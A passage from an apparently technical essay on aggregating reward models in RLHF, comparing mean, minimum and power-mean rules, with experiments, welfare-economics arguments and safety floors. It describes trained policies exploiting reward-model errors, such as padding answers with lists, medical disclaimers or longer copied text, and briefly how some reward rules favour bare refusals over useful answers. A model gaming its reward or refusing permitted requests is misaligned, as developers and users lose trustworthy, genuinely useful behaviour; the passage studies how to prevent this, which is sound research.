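| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Minimum's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45σ | 1.16σ |
| 0.4 | 0.72σ | 0.90σ |
| 0.9 | 0.96σ | 0.37σ |

The minimum therefore gives the least protection against error when the ensemble is least reliable. An and colleagues had a similar problem when the members of their ensemble responded almost identically to changes in an action. On one simulated robot task, they needed 500 members for stable learning. Adding a training term that made the members differ cut the required number to as little as a tenth.

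We can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this by substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble overrate answers written as lists by two points. They give the same scores as five accurate models would if lists were worth two points more. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or problems with checkable answers.

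A larger ensemble does not solve the problem either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses training on the mean of n reward models. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. But if the models share a bias, training converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

### Tests against a larger reward model

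In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the mean and the minimum using models that are very small by today's standards. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, and the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels and used them to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They then scored the policy's responses with the gold model to see when true quality began to fall.

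In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy, but the minimum didn't. All the ensemble rules still did much better than a single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. Much of the gain therefore came from using five models instead of one.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, taking the minimum reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to reduce its final score considerably.

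The team also tested the mean minus a multiple of the variance between members, which performed about as well as the minimum. During training on noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold under the plain mean but about 20% with the variance penalty. That supports the explanation above, since a policy that exploits one member's errors should move towards responses where the members disagree.

However, the experiment may understate shared errors because it flips labels at random. Human annotators may systematically prefer certain responses, such as longer ones, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn that preference.

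### Errors shared across real ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons.

The reward models agreed much less about the responses that optimisation selects. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the summary it scored highest out of 64, and its picks averaged 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different seeds, like the one Coste and colleagues used, can therefore miss about half of the overrating that a more varied ensemble would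 reveal.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation and, for best-of-n only, the minimum. The table gives the win rates over the starting policy for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. A larger T5 reward model was the judge:

| Task and reward model size | One reward model | Mean of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
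| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The mean beats the minimum in five of the six rows. The exception is the smallest model on summaries, where the team suspects that disagreement between members is a bigger problem. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. The best-of-n tests also used at most 64 responses, so they optimized against the reward models far less than Coste and colleagues' experiment, which used 12,500.

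Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward more strongly, and the team found errors there that ensembles didn't prevent. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers.

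All these policies were trained on the mean, so the experiment doesn't show what the minimum would have done. When every member rewards short summaries, the minimum rewards them too. The effect on lists is less clear. Only three of the five members produced policies with about as many lists as the ensemble did, so the other two might have kept a policy trained on the minimum from producing as many.

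### Newer evidence on shared errors

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another. It counted the majority choice of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

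The most relevant figure for the minimum is how often every judge is wrong, which was on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of those items may be ambiguous, since the test deliberately included questions on which people disagree. But nobody was optimising against these judges, and training would push a policy toward cases where all of them are wrong.

Afrin and Shihab compared aggregation rules. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models chose among them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The minimum picked a correct answer for 13 of them, the mean for 12 and the best single reward model for 9. No rule was clearly better than the mean. With so few correct answers, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but every rule failed on most of the 44 problems.

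### A minimum over policies

An ensemble can also consist of policies. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each with a variant of DPO. Each policy πᵢ has an implied reward of β·log(πᵢ/π_ref). If we put the lowest implied reward into the formula for the best policy under a single reward, π_ref cancels:

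π ∝ π_ref · exp(minᵢ log(πᵢ/π_ref)) = minᵢ πᵢ

So the ensemble gives each response the lowest probability any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. (The full method, PEPO, also subtracts a constant for each member and prompt to give the implied rewards a common zero.) An equally weighted sum of the implied rewards would instead give the geometric mean of the probabilities, as in the product of specialists.

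For example, if two members give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the minimum gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the geometric mean gives about (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). The minimum more strongly favours the second response, on which the members agree.

To sample from the minimum, PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the member it was drawn from. In the example, it accepts half the draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more, so the larger experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token.

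Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite set of prompts and responses. To compete with a good policy, PEPO needs comparisons that cover the responses this policy gives, while ordinary DPO may need comparisons that cover every possible response. In their experiments, DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off when it had two or three members. At its best, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 87.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

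These comparisons don't include an average of the same members, so part of the advantage may come from having an ensemble. Training members on separate subsets should make their errors less correlated, but each member learns from less data. Adding more members made the results worse for two of the models. Separate subsets don't remove biases that come from the shared starting model or appear throughout the comparison data.

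### Between the mean and the minimum

The minimum has its own weakness to a single faulty member. If one reward model gives a good response a very low score, the other four can't correct it. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, also worry that a pure worst case produces mediocre performance everywhere. They train on a mixture:

λ · (nominal reward) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case reward)

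The reward model has five output heads, each of which predicts a score and its own uncertainty. The nominal reward comes from the most confident head. The method is ordinary RLHF at λ = 1 and optimizes only the worst case at λ = 0.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at six values of λ and measured its accuracy on general benchmarks such as science questions and arithmetic. After 200 steps, λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 beat ordinary RLHF by 0.99 and 1.40 percentage points on average. After 800 steps the gains were 2.42 and 2.03 points, partly because ordinary RLHF had started to lose accuracy on some tasks. But ordinary RLHF used only one head at a time, so this comparison again doesn't separate the benefit of using an ensemble from the benefit of caution. In a more direct test, λ = 0.6 beat the mean of all five heads on most of the datasets where training had a substantial effect.

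Yan and colleagues suggest that underrating an answer does less damage than overrating one because most prompts have several good answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another. In line with this, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

They also argue that the minimum keeps training stable when the scores are pure noise, because it varies less than a single score. This is true, but it is a better argument for the mean, which has about two-thirds of the minimum's standard deviation when there are five independent normal scores.

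If the nominal reward is the ensemble mean, the mixture is a milder penalty than the minimum. At λ = 0.6 with five members and normal errors, it subtracts 0.47σ on average, while the minimum subtracts 1.16σ. Coste and colleagues' variance penalty is closely related to Park and colleagues' exponential family of averages, which is approximately the mean plus a/2 times the variance when disagreements are small. Subtracting half the variance, the setting that worked best in the best-of-n tests, therefore corresponds to a = −1. For an ensemble, the exponent sets how much disagreement counts against a response, and a developer can tune it on held-out human judgements.

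All these rules require several scores for each response, which takes more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, including several output heads on one shared network and small adapters on a common model. In one comparison it cites, adapters were more effective against reward hacking than separate heads. Another option is to average the reward models' parameters, but this leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

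### Several objectives, each with uncertain rewards

A developer who trains for helpfulness and safety usually has to deal with a conflict between the objectives and errors in both reward models. The minimum of the two scores is affected by both the conflict and the errors. Suppose a response has a true score of 0.6 on each objective, and each reward model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected minimum is 0.49, so the rule penalises a balanced response as if it were weaker on one objective.

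Taking the minimum across objectives also doesn't protect against overrating the way an ensemble can. If the only safety model gives a dangerous response 0.9, a helpfulness score of 0.9 can't correct it, because helpfulness is not a second estimate of safety. If safety is usually the lower score, training depends mostly on the safety model and its errors, as in Son and colleagues' best-of-K test.

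The remedy is to train several reward models for each objective, combine them cautiously within the objective, and only then combine the objectives. Suppose there are three reward models per objective and three possible responses:

| Response | Helpfulness scores | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Y | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Z | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |

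The two steps can use different rules:

| Within each objective | Across objectives | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | Y |
| Mean | Minimum | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Y |
| Minimum | Mean | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Z |
| Minimum | Minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | X |

Y wins whenever we average within objectives, even if we then take the minimum across them, because the average hides one safety model's low score. If we are cautious within objectives, the choice between X and Z depends on whether a gain in helpfulness should make up for a loss in safety. A developer can therefore be cautious about errors and still use a weighted sum across objectives.

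Taking the minimum in both steps gives the lowest score from any model, so an objective with more reward models tends to score lower. Suppose a developer has five safety models and one helpfulness model, and a response is again worth 0.6 on both objectives. With errors of 0.2, the lowest safety score averages 0.37, while the helpfulness score averages 0.6. Max-min training would then concentrate on safety only because more models had estimated it.

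To avoid this, the developer can compute the cautious score for each objective first and then subtract its average over the reference model's responses. This removes the penalty that was there before training, so an objective is penalized only if its reward models disagree more about the new policy's responses than about the reference model's. The developer still has to compute the cautious score separately for each response, but can average the scores over responses before taking the minimum across objectives.

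## Choosing an exponent and defending the choice

Making reward models more accurate doesn't determine how much a gain on one reward should count against a loss on another. Economists and philosophers debated the same question about people's welfare long before RLHF. John Harsanyi defended the sum, while John Rawls and Amartya Sen argued for prioritizing the worst off.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's main argument appeared in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three premises:

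- Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility (individual rationality).
- Society also ranks gambles by expected utility (social rationality).
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society (Pareto indifference).

Society must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Pareto indifference implies that the social value of a gamble depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. The two rationality premises imply that tossing a coin between two gambles averages both their lists and their social values. Only a linear function turns averages of lists into averages of values, and a linear function is a weighted sum plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and making them equal requires a further judgement that everyone's utility is in the same unit.

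The two versions of the minimum violate different premises. Suppose the two rewards in the A, B and C example belong to two groups. The minimum of expected rewards is 0.2 for A, 0.1 for C and 0.55 for a coin toss between A and C. This violates social rationality, because a gamble can't have a higher expected utility than its best outcome. The expected minimum satisfies social rationality but violates Pareto indifference. If B gave both groups 0.55, they would be indifferent between B and the coin toss, but the expected minimum would be 0.55 for B and 0.15 for the toss.

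The economist Peter Diamond objected to social rationality in 1967 on the grounds that, when two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them. Anyone who agrees has a reason to accept the minimum of expected rewards, which favours randomising in such cases. Someone who thinks fairness depends on what people actually receive will prefer the expected minimum and give up Pareto indifference.

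Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the goal of RLHF. But the utilities in that theorem describe choices between gambles, so it supports adding Bradley–Terry scores only if the scores also predict those choices.

### Rawls, Sen and the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi had used a similar device but gave each person an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to maximizing average utility. Rawls denies that the choosers have any basis for such probabilities. He thinks it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case when probabilities are unknown, when the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and when the other options could have intolerable outcomes. His difference principle concerns income,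 wealth and other resources rather than utility, and basic liberties take priority over it.

Sen's best-known example, from *On Economic Inequality* (1973), compares two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility from any given income. To put numbers on it, suppose the other person's utility is the square root of income and there are 100 units to divide:

| p | Income (disabled person, other) | Utility (disabled person, other) |
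|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 80 | 2.2, 8.9 |
| 0 | 50, 50 | 3.5, 7.1 |
| −1 | 61, 39 | 3.9, 6.2 |
| −∞ | 80, 20 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Maximizing the sum gives the disabled person less income because that person turns income into utility less efficiently. Sen proposed instead that someone who is worse off at every level of income should get more of it. A similar problem could arise for speakers of a language that a model handles badly, if the same amount of training improves their answers half as much. But p = −1 also meets Sen's condition here, so the example is an argument against the sum but doesn't specifically support the minimum.

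Harsanyi argued against using the minimum in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one of his cases, two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin requires giving the dose to the patient with cancer. More generally, it justifies any loss to any number of people for the slightest gain to the worst off.

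For example, suppose one policy gives a reward of 0.30 to one group out of a thousand and 0.90 to the other 999, while a second policy gives every group 0.31. The second policy ranks higher under the minimum, although its total reward is 310, compared with 899.4 for the first. With equal weights and a finite exponent, it ranks higher only when p is below about −211. At p = −10, the first policy's power mean is still 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the second.

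In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that extreme trade-offs like these are unlikely under just institutions, where improving the prospects of the worst off tends to improve other people's too. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he adds that the principle is meant for the basic structure of society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answers that a basic moral principle shouldn't depend on how many people a decision affects.

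A developer can check whether Rawls's first reply holds for a particular model. In the experiments by Srewa and colleagues, one Llama policy gained 0.014 for the worst-off country under the minimum rule but lost 0.075 on the average over countries. This trade-off is far less extreme than Harsanyi's case, but it is still a poor one unless the worst-off country has a very strong claim to priority.

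### From people to objectives

These arguments are about people, and they change when the rewards measure helpfulness and safety. Suppose two policies both average 0.5 on each reward. Half of the first policy's responses score (1, 1) and half score (0, 0). Half of the second policy's responses score (1, 0) and half score (0, 1).

If the rewards belong to two groups, each group does equally well under either policy, so Pareto indifference is plausible. If the rewards are helpfulness and safety, half of the second policy's responses give effective help with something dangerous, and the rest are safe but useless. Most developers would prefer the first policy. The weighted sum and the minimum of expected rewards are the same for both policies because they depend only on each reward's average. The expected minimum is 0.5 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so it favors the first. The average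 product of the two scores has the same values.

So Harsanyi's theorem gives little support to summing objectives. Rawls and Sen don't give much support to taking the minimum either, because nobody can treat an objective unfairly. The better reason to depart from the sum is that helpfulness is worth more in a safe response than in a dangerous one.

Rawls's conditions for maximin partly apply here. A developer may be unable to estimate how often a dangerous answer will lead to disaster, may find the disaster intolerable, and may gain little from making safe answers safer. These conditions support requiring a minimum level of safety, but they don't support a rule that switches to helpfulness whenever helpfulness has the lower score.

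### What people choose

Another way to defend an exponent is to ask people which outcomes they prefer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equal groups. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by the following amounts:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product | Minimum |
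|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The product ranks proposals in the same order as the equal-weight power mean at p = 0. In scenarios where the sum and the product ranked different proposals first, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's top-ranked proposal 116 times out of 216 and the sum's 37 times. With charts, they chose the product's top-ranked proposal between 145 and 165 times.

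This is good evidence against the sum, but it doesn't distinguish the product from the minimum. Every benefit in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, and with those values the proposal with the highest product always has the highest minimum too, sometimes in a tie. Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product over the minimum, but these scenarios could show such a preference only where minimums tie. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst off.

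The wording may also have helped the product, since "compromise" suggests balance. Participants without charts found the task hard. When the sum and the product agreed on a proposal, only 56 of 132 answers matched it, compared with 44 expected from guessing.

The choice of exponent may seldom matter in practice. In three existing data sets about moral choices and social judgements, the sum and the product disagreed in 0.7% to 1.5% of cases, though they disagreed in 17% of cases when the benefits were drawn at random from 1 to 101. A developer can measure how often the rules disagree on sampled responses before spending time on the philosophical arguments.

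*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) compared aggregation rules in an experiment at DeepMind. The team asked small groups of people in Britain for their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 candidate consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. The team then selected statements by the average, product or minimum of these predictions and asked the participants to rate them.

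No rule reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximise. The only clear difference was in the wrong direction, with statements chosen by the average having higher minimum agreement than those chosen by the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules gave similar results because the average was already raising agreement among dissenters. Prediction error may also have contributed, since the minimum relies on one person's predicted score. People who favour balanced outcomes may therefore get them more reliably from a rule that doesn't aim for balance directly.

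### Learning the exponent from judgements

A developer who doesn't want to choose p from first principles can estimate it from people's comparisons between options. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) begins with two options that give two people utilities of (3, 0) and (1, 1). The sum ranks the first option higher and the minimum ranks the second higher. With equal weights, the two power means are equal at p = log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, so anyone who prefers (1, 1) has an exponent below that, and more comparisons narrow the range.

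The number of comparisons needed provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known. If the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people, which is manageable for a handful of reward models.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on utilities estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service, but they simulated the judgements using exponents they had chosen. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an exponent, but it doesn't show which exponent people use. Recovery was less consistent at p = −1.62 than at p = 1.62, which they suggest is because changing a negative exponent makes less difference to the predictions.

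Suppose we ask a judge what equal reward for two groups would be just as good as 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. An answer of 0.45 implies p = −1, but every exponent below −10 implies an answer between 0.30 and 0.32, and few people's judgements are precise enough to distinguish between those exponents.

The estimate also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose the judge says 0.45, and we then add 1 to every reward. The judge's answer now means that (1.9, 1.3) and (1.45, 1.45) are equally good, which implies an exponent of about −5 instead of −1. A developer therefore can't take an exponent from a study that used a different scale.

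### Training at p = 0.5

Xiong and Singh tested an exponent between the two ends. They compared MOPO, their projection method, with rewarded soups, multi-objective decoding (MOD) and a baseline that ran PPO on the power mean of each response's rewards. The table gives the distances from the target at p = 0.5 with equal weights, where lower is better:

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and humour |
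|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.015 | 0.720 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.078 | 0.882 |
| MOD | 0.103 | 0.723 |
| PPO on the power mean | 1.314 | 1.970 |

MOPO and MOD differ only in their weights, so the gap between them shows the effect of adjusting the weights. That gap was large for the first pair of rewards and negligible for the second. Over five sets of weights for each pair, MOPO came closest to the target in nine of the ten settings, though its lead was 0.003 or less in two of them.

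The large distances for PPO may come from how Xiong and Singh handled negative scores. A power mean at p = 0.5 needs non-negative rewards, so they replaced every negative score with zero, which they suggest may have removed the gradient. PPO doesn't differentiate the reward itself, but the effect is similar, because it can't learn from responses with equal rewards. For example, scores of (1, −3) and (1, −0.1) both become (1, 0), with a power mean of 0.25, so the reward doesn't favor the second response. Just above zero, however, the mean rises steeply. Raising the second score from 0 to 0.01 increases it from 0.25 to 0.30.

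The distances support this explanation. In the first column, the target is a power mean of at least 0.5. A policy with average rewards of (0, 0) would be 0.71 away from it, the greatest distance possible with non-negative averages. A distance of 1.314 therefore means that at least one average was negative, in the region where clipping hides improvements. The same reasoning applies to the second column, where the limit is 1.84.

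So these results are evidence against clipping, not against p = 0.5. Instead of clipping the scores, a developer who wants an intermediate exponent can use Wang and colleagues' transformed scores, which still distinguish a bad response from a worse one.

### Floors and constraints

Many developers don't want helpfulness and safety to be equal. They want enough safety, and then as much helpfulness as possible. *Safe RLHF* turns this into a constrained problem, which in terms of rewards is to maximise E[helpfulness] subject to E[safety] ≥ f, where f is the floor. Training uses the combined objective

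E[helpfulness] + λ · (E[safety] − f)

and raises λ while average safety is below the floor, then lowers it when safety is above the floor. Like max-min training, this is a weighted sum with weights that change during training. *Safe RLHF* also asks annotators whether each response is safe, and uses the answers to give its safety score a meaningful zero.

In the example with A, B and C, let the first reward now represent helpfulness and the second safety, with no KL penalty. With a safety floor of 0.4, the best policy gives A 71% of the time and C 29%, for an average helpfulness of 0.74. The final λ is 9/7, which corresponds to weights of 7/16 and 9/16, the hardest weights from the max-min problem. Raising the floor to 0.55 gives the max-min policy itself. A floor can therefore reproduce the max-min rule, but it can also select other points on the Pareto front. No policy can meet a floor above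 0.9, so λ would keep rising until training ignored helpfulness.

A floor on the average safety score still allows individual responses to score below it. With a floor of 0.4, 71% of the responses score only 0.2. A developer who cares about individual responses needs to penalise each one that scores too low.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) puts a soft floor on the harmlessness score r. Above a threshold τ, it replaces r with log(r − τ + 1), so further gains count for less and less. Below τ, it multiplies the shortfall by a penalty factor. It then adds the unchanged helpfulness score. With the paper's settings (τ = 0 and a penalty factor of 2), raising harmlessness from −1 to 0 adds 2 points to the total, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.22.

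They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model this way and compared it with one trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged the answers. Leaving out ties, the model trained with the soft floor won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so it won about 34% of the total and lost about 11%.

The plain sum may have been a weak baseline. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned the soft floor but left both weights in the sum at one, although the soft floor doubles the weight on harmlessness below the threshold. The model trained on the sum had also learned to exploit the reward models, answering a question about food and culture with a string of medical disclaimers. When the team kept the logarithm but dropped the extra penalty, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%. Weakening the pressure for harmlessness should have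 made the model more helpful, so some of these differences probably come from unstable training.

### How deployed models combine rewards

Published accounts of deployed models describe several rules for combining rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a reward for correct answers to one for keeping to a single language. *Llama 2* uses the safety score instead of the helpfulness score if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for safety-related prompts, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the product h·s, where h and s are the response's helpfulness and safety scores, both between 0 and 1.

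To compare these rules, suppose a user asks a question that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the possible responses have these scores:

| Response | h, s | Average | Product | Minimum | Llama 2 rule, untagged prompt | Llama 2 rule, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer with one borderline detail | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
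| General answer without risky details | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The average scores the dangerous answer almost as high as the refusal. The Llama 2 rule's result depends heavily on whether the prompt is tagged. The borderline answer wins if the prompt is untagged, because its safety score is above 0.15 and is therefore ignored, while a bare refusal scores as well as a useful answer if the prompt is tagged. The product and the minimum both rank the general answer first and give the dangerous one a score of zero.

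Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s ranks single responses in the same order as a power mean with p = 0. That exponent requires scores with a true zero, which these have, since s = 0 means a severe or definite violation of the safety policy. When a response is fully safe, the product equals h, so training optimizes helpfulness alone.

A product's weakness is that every response with a zero score gets the same reward. If refusals counted as completely unhelpful, refusing would get no more reward than giving dangerous instructions. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by giving credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer alternative. They also give minor violations a safety score between 0 and 1, so the model can learn to make violations less severe.

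In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two similar models, one with this method and one to either comply or refuse. The model trained with this method was safer on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly malicious ones. But the experiment didn't compare multiplying the two scores with summing them or taking their minimum, so it is stronger evidence for judging the response instead of the request than for multiplying.

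### Incentives to misreport

When rewards come from people who care about the result, the rule also affects whether they have a reason to answer honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that lying can pay under both the sum and the minimum. In each of their examples, two labellers have different values for responses a and b, and the first labeller pretends to get nothing from a:

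| Rule | True rewards from a | True rewards from b | Honest result | First labeller's false reward from a | Result after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0 | a | 0 | b |
| Minimum | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.375 | a | 0 | b |

The lie raises the first labeller's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 in both cases. For the minimum, this assumes that the policy always gives the same response. If it can choose at random, the max-min policy after the lie gives b only 57% of the time, and the liar's true reward is 0.64, so lying still helps, but by less.

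The weighted sum and the minimum give you somewhat different reasons to misreport your preferences. Under the sum, it helps to exaggerate how much you care. Under the minimum, exaggerating helps only if it makes you look like the worst-off person, so you are tempted to overstate how badly the options you like less would serve you.

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single dishonest labeller makes a sum-based method choose a response that is worth almost nothing to everyone. They also prove that, with k labellers, any method under which honesty is always the best strategy can, in the worst case, reach only 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which such a method must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

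The proposed compromise is to fit a separate reward model to each labeller and take the median of each parameter. If five people's values for some feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and the person whose value is 5 can't raise the median by reporting 500. Under extra assumptions about which policies are possible, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons.

They also claim that the resulting policy approaches the one with the best average reward as the number of labellers grows. But the median needs the same symmetry condition as the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues. Without it, the median can protect against exaggeration by ignoring a minority that really cares more, however many labellers take part.
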